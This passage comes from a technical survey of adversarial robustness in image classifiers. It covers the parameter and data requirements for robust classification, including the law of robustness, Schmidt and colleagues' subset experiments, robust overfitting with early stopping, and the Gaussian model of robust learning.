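Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests thinking of g as hard only for networks of some bounded size. A random g is also impossible to learn without seeing most of the strings, so a learner in this example would have too little data as well as too few parameters. The more plausible lesson for images is that a network can use an easy, fragile feature and never solve the harder problem. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes the related argument that a network that minimises its training error will fit simple features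 first and may ignore complex robust ones.

### Fitting the training set and classifying new inputs

Nakkiran's example relies on a hard function, but *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that robust classification can require exponentially many parameters even when a flat boundary separates the classes. The paper assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart in the ℓ∞ norm and that the perturbation budget is smaller than r. A classifier that compares an input's distances to the two classes is then robust.

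Li and colleagues first show that robustness on a finite training set takes a fairly modest number of parameters. If the perturbation budget is below r/2, a ReLU network with about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify N training examples in d dimensions with no robust errors. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Their lower bound for robustly fitting any such dataset is much lower, about √(Nd), or 12,400, so the true requirement could lie anywhere between the two. Earlier work they cite shows that fitting separated data without robustness takes only about √N parameters, or 224 for CIFAR-10.

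Li and colleagues' construction for robust training uses very wide layers, while non-robust fitting can use layers of constant width. They suggest that this difference may explain why width helps adversarial training, but only if no narrower construction exists.

The result is different for robust accuracy on new inputs. The proof extends the alternating points from the start of this section to d dimensions and replaces the regular pattern with arbitrary labels. It places a grid of points on the flat surface where the last coordinate is 0.5, with K positions in each of the other d − 1 coordinates, where K is 1/(2r) rounded down. It then moves each point a tiny distance up or down, depending on its label. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate labels all the moved points correctly. But each moved point's box contains the original grid point, so a robust classifier has to give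 the right label at every grid point. The last coordinate doesn't help there, because it is always 0.5.

With r = 0.1 there are K = 5 positions per coordinate. The grid has 25 points in three dimensions and 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, in eleven. If networks of size M can achieve 90% robust accuracy for every possible labelling, then a single larger network, of size about M³, can represent all of them. Li and colleagues count the labellings that this larger network must be able to produce and conclude that its VC dimension is at least 0.05·K^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most roughly the square of its size, which is about M⁶ for the larger network, so M must be at least about K^((d−1)/6). The argument applies to any model whose VC dimension grows polynomially with its number of parameters.

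For CIFAR-10's perturbation budget and input dimension, this bound is around 10⁶⁰⁰ parameters. People recognise slightly perturbed photographs with vastly fewer brain connections, so photographs can't be anything like this worst case. The theorem shows that some linearly separable tasks are this hard, but doesn't identify which ones. It also requires a distribution that spreads probability fairly evenly over the whole grid, while photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space.

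Li and colleagues therefore also consider data on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional space around it. Its intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which the data can vary. They prove that a network whose size is exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, is enough for zero robust test error. In this result the adversary can only move inputs along the manifold. Ordinary pixel attacks move inputs off it, so this upper bound on the required network size doesn't cover the attacks in the experiments.

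They also prove a lower bound that is exponential in k, of order

(2r√(d/k))^(−k/2)

which grows with k only if 2r√(d/k) is less than 1. They cite work that reduces MNIST's 784 pixels to about 10 dimensions. At the usual MNIST budget r must exceed 0.3, and the expression in brackets is then at least 0.6 × √78.4, or about 5.3. The bound is far below one parameter, so it gives no information about MNIST.

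Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks can't express a robust classifier, not because the training algorithms are poor. Their theorems would lead one to expect high robust accuracy on the training set and low robust accuracy on the test set, but a shortage of data would produce the same gap. One could tell the two explanations apart by adding training data without enlarging the network. If the network can't express a robust classifier, its robust test accuracy should soon stop rising.

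### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) studies label noise, a more ordinary obstacle than arbitrary labels. Suppose the labels are partly random numbers between −1 and 1, so that even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of σ². A model whose error on the n training points is lower than σ² must have fitted some of the noise.

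Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance in the input. If f(x) = 1 and the Lipschitz constant is L, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can make the output negative. The law of robustness is a lower bound on this constant. With high probability, every function f in a class with p parameters that satisfies

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ

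also satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ (γ/σ)·√(nd/p)

A model with as many parameters as training points must have a Lipschitz constant of order √d. The Lipschitz constant can be independent of d only if the model has about nd parameters. The next table gives √(nd/p) for CIFAR-10's n and d.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (= n) | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
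| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 46 million (roughly a WideResNet-34-10) | 1.8 |
| 154 million (= nd) | 1 |

Because of the square root, the bound changes gradually around nd parameters. A network with nd/4 parameters has a bound only twice as large as one with nd.

The theorem requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry. A distribution has this property, with constant c, if for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

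Pr[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

A smooth function of a high-dimensional input takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. With d = 3,072 and c = 1, a function with L = 10 differs from its mean by 1 or more with a probability of at most 4 in 10 million, but with L = 30 the bound is 36%. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, as do uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, when scaled to a diameter of about 1. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, which could represent different classes of image.

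The proof is simplest when the labels are coin flips of +1 and −1 and f has to match them exactly. If the mean of f is zero or negative, f is at least 1 above its mean wherever it equals +1. By isoperimetry, this has probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). If the mean is positive, the same bound holds for −1. About half the labels are ones that f rarely produces, and the points are independent, so the probability that a fixed f fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

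Now consider a class of N functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), which is

N·exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/log N. A model with p parameters represents infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid barely changes the function. The number of grid settings is exponential in p, so log N is about p, up to a logarithmic factor, and the law follows. Bubeck and Sellke extend this to approximate fitting by showing that any function with an error below σ² must be correlated with the noise in the labels, then applying the same counting argument to that correlation.

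The theorem is close to the best possible. For n random points on a sphere, one can store every point and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and add up smooth bumps:

f(x) = Σ g(‖x − xᵢ‖)·yᵢ

Here g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. The points are almost always at least 1 apart, so the bumps don't interfere, and f fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. A smaller model can first project the points to p/n dimensions, which brings them closer together and makes the function steeper by the factor in the law. For example, projecting 50,000 points to 30 dimensions gives a model with 1.5 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant of about 10.

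Compressing a model does not avoid the bound. If all but s of the weights are zero, s replaces p in the bound, up to a logarithmic factor in p. Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one gains at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. Weights of unlimited size would avoid the bound, since a single real number with enough digits could encode any smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that exploits this, using a very contrived activation function. For a network with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour depth over width, but the dependence on D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate.

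### Numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the MNIST width experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The law in its plain form predicts far too many parameters, about 47 million, or one for each of the 60,000 × 784 pixel values in MNIST's training set.

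Bubeck and Sellke replace the number of pixels in their law with an effective dimension, the dimension of the surface near which the images lie. The law provably holds with this dimension for some kinds of curved surface. For MNIST, effective dimensions between 15 and 150 give a prediction of about 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the observed size than the roughly 60,000 parameters predicted by the rule of thumb of one parameter per training point. But the test is weak, because the prediction spans a factor of ten and nobody has measured the effective dimension for this purpose.

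The same uncertainty matters more for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke take 14 million images of about 200,000 values each and guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. They conclude that a good robust model needs at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

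Yet they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which lowers the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size that networks of the time had already reached. They warn that such an estimate may be too low for their purpose, because a surface of small radius ρ behaves as if its dimension were larger by a factor of 1/ρ². With ρ = 0.1, 40 becomes 4,000 and the prediction rises to 56 billion. These figures also assume the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images. Most robustness experiments use the version with 1,000 categories, which has only about 1.3 million images and so lowers the prediction about tenfold. Depending on these choices, the predicted size ranges from tens of millions to tens of billions of parameters, so it gives little guidance about how large a network to build.

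The law also uses the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments use ℓ∞. A rough conversion treats the images as if they filled the cube of possible pixel values and ignores constants. If the cube is scaled to a diameter of 1, as the theorem assumes, an attack that changes every pixel by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε. A function that fits labels of ±1 withstands the attack if its Lipschitz constant is below 1/ε, which is about 32 for CIFAR-10 and 3.3 for MNIST. The law then requires only ε²nd parameters, or about 150,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4.2 million for MNIST.

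The MNIST figure happens to be close to the size of Mądry and colleagues' best network. But CIFAR-10 is much harder in practice, and networks 300 times larger than the law's figure for it still misclassify about half of the attacked test images. The law's parameter count does not capture whatever makes CIFAR-10 hard.

### Fitting noise and classifying robustly

Matching the law implies little about test accuracy. The sum of bumps matches it, fits every training label and is smooth, but it outputs zero for any input at least 1 away from all the training points, which in the theorem's setting includes nearly every new input. So nd parameters may be necessary for a smooth fit to noisy data, but they don't guarantee a robust classifier. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, and leave the link to robust test error as an open problem.

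The law also doesn't apply to a classifier that leaves the noise unfitted. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early might prevent a network from fitting the noise. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training has a similar effect by itself. Some of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong had incorrect labels. The networks also failed on unusual but correctly labelled images, such as a rare kind of dog, which partly explains their lower clean accuracy. If robust training leaves much of the noise unfitted, a network might be robust with far fewer than nd parameters. But the networks in the width experiments fit nearly all of their training data, so the law's premise may hold for the largest of them.

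When the training data are dense enough, a classifier that fits noisy labels is vulnerable to adversarial attack however many parameters it has. Sanyal and colleagues consider a distribution concentrated in small balls, each with inputs from one class only. Given enough training points with some labels flipped at random, nearly every ball contains a mislabelled point. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at that point, and an adversary can move any other input in the ball to it.

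Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a similar bound for the Lipschitz constant. For any distribution on a bounded space and any model, fitting n training points below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), where d is the dimension, because n points in a bounded space can't all be far apart. They call this a curse of big data. For images, the bound is too weak to matter in practice if d is the number of pixel values, since n^(1/d) is only about 1.004 for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

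Wu, Huang and Zhang's other result drops the isoperimetry assumption. The bound then covers more distributions but weakens to √(n/p), which no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters. They consider this more consistent with practice, since networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. But the weaker bound does not show that n parameters are enough, and they say that extra parameters are necessary but not sufficient. Where isoperimetry holds, the requirement of nd parameters still applies. They also argue that their bound is tight, citing a result for two-layer networks by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. But that result is stated in neurons, each with about d weights, so in terms of parameters it matches √(nd/p) instead.

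### Classifiers with discrete outputs

A Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier. A network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the Lipschitz constant 1,000 times larger without changing any prediction. The predictions themselves have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they jump from one class to another.

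von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes, and call it class stability. For a finite class of classifiers, under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, they prove the following. If a classifier's training error is lower, by γ, than the best true error in the class, its class stability S is at most about

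S ≤ (1/γ)·√(p/(nd))

or a term of order 1/√d, whichever is larger. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the part of the number of parameters. With p = n, the average distance to the boundary is of order 1/√d, or about 0.02 for CIFAR-10 when the data have a diameter of about 1. A distance that doesn't shrink with the dimension needs p of order nd, as in the original law.

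Extending this result to infinite classes of classifiers requires an additional assumption, because rounding the parameters can now change the answers. For example, the classifier sign(w·tanh(x)) reverses all its answers when w goes from slightly above zero to slightly below. von Berg and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the scores are well away from zero on average, relative to their Lipschitz constant. Under this assumption, a robust classifier still needs about nd parameters.

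They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each had at least 99% training accuracy. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer. For each image they increased the perturbation until an attack changed the network's answer, then averaged the sizes at which this happened to estimate class stability. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar pattern.

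This result agrees with the direction of the law but tests little else. The largest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, well below nd, so the experiment can't show whether anything changes when the parameter count reaches nd. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only around 50%. The measured distances come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds.

The networks had no adversarial training either, and Rakin and colleagues' undefended networks had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at every size. So a network's average distance can increase without giving it useful robustness. Wu, Chen and colleagues found, by contrast, that the perturbation stability of adversarially trained WideResNets fell with width. Both results can be right, because Wu, Chen and colleagues used a different norm and a fixed budget instead of an average distance. The law doesn't guarantee that a wider network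 will be more stable, since its bound only limits how stable a small network can be.

Whether having enough parameters is also sufficient for robustness depends on the model and how it is trained. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), cited by von Berg and colleagues, studied the original, Lipschitz version of the law. They proved that large size is sufficient for networks when they behave almost linearly around their starting weights, but not for random features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer.

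## Experiments on training set size

Adversarial training had earlier given very different results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues tested whether a shortage of images limits robust accuracy. They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Training curves on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues trained a convolutional network against PGD on MNIST's 60,000 training images. Its robust accuracy on test images stayed close to its robust accuracy on training images and ended at around 90%.

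A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 learned to classify nearly all the attacked training images correctly, but it got only 47% of attacked test images right, which was then the best published result. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so it had not simply memorised the training images, but much of its robustness didn't extend beyond them.

Li and colleagues' theorems imply that a network too small to classify new images robustly could produce the same curves, so the curves alone can't show that more images would have helped.

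### Training on subsets

Schmidt and colleagues therefore drew random subsets of different sizes from each training set. They kept the classes balanced so that a small subset would not end up with very few images of one class, such as ships. Each subset contained all the images in the next smaller one, which makes the results for neighbouring sizes easier to compare.

On each subset they trained some networks on clean images and others against PGD, with a fixed perturbation budget ε for each network. They then attacked every network with 20-step PGD at several test budgets. The step size for k steps was 2.5ε/k, so a pixel could cross the whole allowed range of 2ε in 16 steps.

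The MNIST experiments used a small convolutional network with a strong penalty on large weights, to limit overfitting on the smallest subsets. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network with 16 to 64 filters per layer. The SVHN experiments also included a larger version with up to 256 filters per layer, because the small one performed poorly against large perturbations.

For each subset size and test budget, they reported the best accuracy that any of these networks reached. They wanted to measure how much data the task needs, and a single network might do badly for other reasons, such as an unsuitable training budget. Standard training usually gave the best clean accuracy. Training at the largest budget gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test budget, including the smaller ones.

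On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. Only SVHN was large enough for the curves to level off, and standard accuracy reached its maximum there with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, robust learning needs more data than standard learning, whatever the learning algorithm.

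Later work mostly supports this. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and concluded that models need more samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. They caution that most of these papers report experiments only on images, and that most of the theory relies on very simple artificial distributions.

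### How far the subset curves measure the dataset

The best result over several settings gives a lower bound on what the best possible learner could do with a given number of images, but the bound may be loose if a better network was not tried. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found that fixing the first layer to a simple thresholding operation greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, so the original network's curve partly reflected its architecture.

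Capacity is a particular concern on CIFAR-10. The network in the subset experiments had about as many filters as the narrow network of Mądry and colleagues, which fitted its attacked training images poorly. A network that can't fit the images it has will gain less from additional ones, so the robust curve for CIFAR-10 may flatten too early and understate the benefit of data. The wide network did fit its training set, so its training curves are better evidence that CIFAR-10 is too small.

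The levelling off of robust accuracy on SVHN is ambiguous for the same reason. It could reflect the limit of what can be learned from the data or the limit of the larger network. However, robust accuracy kept rising after standard accuracy had stopped, so the extra images were still improving robustness at that point.

Comparing clean and robust accuracy at the same level is also problematic, because the tasks differ in difficulty. An accuracy of 47% on clean CIFAR-10 images is poor, but 47% under attack was the state of the art in 2018, so the first should take fewer images to reach. The SVHN result avoids this comparison because it is based on the training set size at which each curve stops rising.

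The choice of attack matters less. A stronger attack than 20-step PGD would lower the robust accuracy curves, but probably by only a few percentage points, as AutoAttack did for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, while the gap between standard and robust accuracy is about 40 points. Selecting the best network by its test accuracy also has a small effect, perhaps one point.

### Robust overfitting

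The length of training turned out to matter more. Practitioners usually train image classifiers until the training loss stops falling, because accuracy on new clean images tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a different pattern in adversarial training, which they named robust overfitting. Past a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set but falls on the test set.

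They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide residual network, ε = 8/255 and a 10-step PGD attack. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% soon after the first reduction, then declined for the rest of training, ending at 48.6%.

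The next table gives their results for PGD training against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the network with the highest robust test accuracy, and the last figure is an average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Standard accuracy, best | Standard accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
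| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. On the three smaller datasets, standard accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by seven or eight points.

The ImageNet result is less certain, since the direction of the effect is clear but its size is not. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of training one from the start. Its robust accuracy fluctuated a lot, with a standard deviation of about nine points over the last five epochs, and its clean accuracy also collapsed.

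Robust overfitting differs from the failure of FGSM training because the attack is the same in training and testing, and the network actually withstands it on the training set. The training results therefore can't be used to detect robust overfitting.

The sudden jump comes after the first reduction in the learning rate, so Rice and colleagues tested whether the schedule was the cause. They tried reducing the rate linearly, along a cosine curve, in many small steps and in a cycle. These schedules smoothed the curves, but the networks still overfitted, and their best checkpoints were worse than those from the abrupt reduction.

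They also varied network width. At every width, the last checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one, so using a smaller network did not avoid the problem. As width increased, the robust error of the fully trained networks rose over some range and then fell again, a pattern called double descent that also occurs in standard training. The error of the best checkpoint kept falling. Greater width therefore helped while longer training hurt, although both let a network fit its training set more closely.

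### How much of the gap early stopping removes

The remedy is to stop training at the best point, or to save the network regularly and keep the best version. Choosing that version by test accuracy uses information a developer shouldn't have, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the version that was best on the test set.

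The 47% robust accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2018 is close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues got at the end of training, which suggests that robust overfitting had lowered the 2018 result. With the same kind of network and the same images, stopping training earlier adds about eight points. How much a shortage of data lowers robust accuracy therefore depends on the training procedure.

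Early stopping leaves most of the gap between standard and robust test accuracy in place. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 38.0 points below standard accuracy at the end of training and 29.3 points below at the best checkpoint, a reduction of a little under a quarter. Early stopping removed about a fifth of the gap on SVHN and about a quarter on CIFAR-100. The best CIFAR-10 network still failed on 43.2% of attacked test images.

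Early stopping shrinks the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust training and test accuracy, by more than it raises robust test accuracy, because it also leaves robust training accuracy lower than it would have been. The reduction in the gap is therefore partly misleading. If training accuracy fell from 99% to 70% and test accuracy stayed at 50%, the gap would shrink by 29 points, but the classifier would be no better. Test accuracy is a safer measure of what early stopping achieves.

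The subset experiments are harder to reinterpret. If those networks also trained past their best point, their robust accuracy curves are too low, possibly by more for small subsets, which a network can memorise more easily. Early stopping might then reduce the number of images needed to reach a given robust accuracy, but it is unlikely to remove the difference from standard learning, because the gap at the best checkpoint is so large.

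Rice and colleagues also tried common remedies for overfitting on ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties discourage large weights, cutout blanks out a random square of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Method | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% (at the chosen checkpoint) |
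| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The penalties, cutout and mixup were either too weak to prevent overfitting or so strong that the network fitted poorly. None of them did much better than early stopping alone. Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, clearly did, as expected if the remaining gap comes largely from too little data.

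Early stopping also explains some apparent progress in training methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial advance over plain PGD training, but that training run was stopped soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training with early stopping. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to about 49%.

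### Hard examples and memorisation

Early stopping avoids robust overfitting but does not explain why it happens. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace this overfitting to the images that are hardest for a network to learn. They rank the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassifies them during training.

Under PGD training, the network had already learned the easiest 10,000 images by epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped. Its robust accuracy on the hardest 10,000 began to rise only then, as its robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Under standard training, test accuracy declined only slightly after the same point.

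To find out what a network learns from hard images, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the hardest 5,000. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those 5,000 images, and the second got 0%. So the first network had memorised them, and training on the other 45,000 images did not help the second classify them robustly. When they left out the easiest 5,000 instead, the network still classified many of those robustly.

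They also trained networks on the hardest 10,000 images alone. Standard training gave 77.6% clean test accuracy, almost the same as the 78.5% from the easiest 10,000. With PGD training, the hard images gave 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easy ones. The 8.7% is below the 10% that a network would get by always giving the same answer.

When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10,000 images from the full training set, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.7%. This is stronger evidence than the matching curves, because they changed the training set and measured the effect. But the gain was only 1.6 points, and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Robust accuracy fell again when they removed more than about a fifth of the images, so many fairly hard images are useful.

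Less data helped here, but this result and the finding that robust learning needs more data can both hold if an image is hard because the training set contains too few others like it. A larger dataset would then turn some hard images into ordinary ones. Sanyal and colleagues observed that adversarially trained networks fail on rare but correctly labelled images, which fits this explanation. Mislabelled images, though, would stay hard however many similar images the dataset contained.

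Lee and colleagues model hard images more pessimistically, as having no robust features. In their model, a normal image has a strong feature that survives the attack. A hard image instead has weak features, which the attack can reverse, and a "memorisation feature", which is strong in training but weak on new images. Adversarial training on m normal and n hard images gives the strong feature and the memorisation feature weights in the ratio m to n. They prove that robust accuracy on new images falls as n grows.

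The proof depends on the constant b that the classifier adds to its score. New normal images have a memorisation feature of zero, so their score is w₀x₀ + b, where x₀ is the strong feature. Hard images reduce w₀, which gives b more influence on the answer. If b is zero, reducing w₀ never changes the sign of the score, so accuracy on both normal and hard test images doesn't depend on n. The theorem therefore describes one way hard images could do harm, and the experiments are better evidence that they do.

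### Shared features and noise

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study which features the network uses rather than which images it fits. Some features, such as wheels, belong to several classes, so they help to tell a truck from a frog but not from a car.

The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score by adding up one contribution from each feature. Wei and colleagues averaged these contributions over attacked test images of each class, then measured how similar the resulting lists were between classes. High similarity means the network relies on features shared between classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, similarity increased up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had dropped considerably by the end.

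Their explanation is that shared features lower the loss early in training, when the network confuses trucks with almost everything. Later, little loss remains, and much of it arises because a truck's wheels still raise the score for "car". The network can reduce that loss further by relying on features specific to trucks, but it then loses evidence that would have helped it withstand attacks on new images.

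This account fits two other findings. Robust overfitting is milder at small budgets, such as 2/255, where shared features dropped less. It is also milder when the training labels are another network's predicted probabilities, which can give an image of a truck some probability of being a car. With such labels, Wei and colleagues found little difference in shared features between the best and last checkpoints. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and a network that memorises its training images might use fewer shared features as a side effect.

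*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks individual test images. Some withstand the attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one, even though the network still classifies their clean versions correctly. The paper attributes this to the network fitting noise in the training images while keeping the useful features. Fitting the noise moves the decision boundary closer to some test images, which makes them easier to attack.

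The two explanations differ on whether the network loses robust features or keeps them and adds fragile ones. Correct answers on clean images don't show which is right, because a network that ignores wheels may still recognise an unperturbed truck from its other features. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further work that traces poor robust generalization to other causes: the limited expressive power of networks, the stability of the training algorithm and the order in which networks learn different kinds of features.

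## The Gaussian model and its square-root-of-dimension gap

The subset experiments can't rule out that a better learner would have needed fewer images. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also analysed a task so simple that one can calculate how well any learner could do with a given number of samples. The best classifier for this task is linear, and finding a good one takes little more than averaging the samples, so neither capacity nor computation limits the learner, and it can fail only for lack of data.

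### The model and a single sample

In the Gaussian model, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is a list of d numbers with the distribution

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I)

The Gaussian model draws each input with label y = ±1 from a normal distribution centred at yθ, with independent noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. One class is centred at θ and the other at −θ, and σ determines how much they overlap. The learner doesn't know the vector θ. Its length ‖θ‖₂ is √d, where d is the dimension, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with the dimension as c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

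"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" proves that robust learning is possible for perturbation budgets ε up to 1/4. If every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, the class centres θ and −θ differ by 2 in each coordinate, and an adversary with this budget can shift each coordinate by at most 1/4. A classifier that knew θ would therefore be both accurate and robust.

The obvious learner averages the training inputs after flipping the sign of those with label −1:

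w = (1/n)(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)

It then classifies a new input by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Each product yᵢxᵢ equals θ plus noise of size σ, and averaging n of them reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so

w = θ + (σ/√n)·g

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers.

With a single sample, w is mostly noise. At σ = 50, each coordinate of θ has a size of about 1 and the noise on it a size of about 50. The cosine of the angle between w and θ is only 0.02, so the two vectors are almost at right angles. Yet w still classifies clean inputs well. In this model the standard error of a linear classifier is

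Φ( −⟨w, θ⟩ / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. In ⟨w, θ⟩ the noise from different coordinates largely cancels, which leaves about ‖θ‖₂² = d. The length ‖w‖₂ is about σ√d, nearly all of it noise. This gives

⟨w, θ⟩ / (σ‖w‖₂) ≈ d / (σ²√d) = √d / σ² = 1/c²

Noise of order d^(1/4) is a convenient choice because the ratio then does not depend on the dimension, so one sample is equally useful in every dimension. With c = 1/2, the ratio is 4 and the error rate is about 0.003%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one sample gives a standard classification error of at most 1%, with high probability, whenever c is below a certain constant.

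A calculation for this specific distribution was necessary because general theory would have hidden the difference between standard and robust learning. A classical bound for linear classifiers says that the number of samples grows as (ρ/γ)², where ρ is the length of the inputs and γ is the margin between the classes. Here ρ is of order d^(3/4) and γ at most of order √d, so the bound asks for about √d samples even for standard learning, where one is enough. (Schmidt and colleagues write d^(1/4), which is the ratio before squaring.)

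### What the attack does to the noise

For a linear classifier the robust error also has an exact formula, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state for many kinds of perturbation. For ℓ∞ attacks it is

Φ( −(⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

The only new part is ε‖w‖₁, the most that the adversary can take off the score. Because ‖w‖₁ sums absolute values, the noise in different coordinates adds up in this term instead of cancelling. At σ = 50, the coordinates of a single sample have an average absolute value of about 40, so the attack takes about 40 times as much off the score with w as it would with an all-ones θ.

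Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, a set of lecture notes, split the score of an attacked input into four parts. Let η be the noise in w, δ the perturbation, and +1 the correct label. Then

⟨w, x + δ⟩ = ⟨θ, x⟩ + ⟨η, x⟩ + ⟨θ, δ⟩ + ⟨η, δ⟩

The table gives the size of each part when d is 100 million, σ = 50, ε = 1/4 and every coordinate of θ is 1.

| Part of the score | General size | 1 sample | 100 samples |
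|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨θ, x⟩, the signal | d | 100 million | 100 million |
| ⟨η, x⟩, random error | σ²√(d/n) | 25 million | 2.5 million |
| ⟨θ, δ⟩, attack on the true θ | εd | 25 million | 25 million |
| ⟨η, δ⟩, attack on the noise | 0.8·εσd/√n | 1,000 million | 100 million |

Cagnetta and colleagues give the effect of the attack on the true θ as ε√d, which is right if θ has a single non-zero coordinate. One perturbation can't maximize the damage from both θ and η, so the total isn't simply the sum of the last two rows. With this much noise, the attack on η causes nearly all of the damage.

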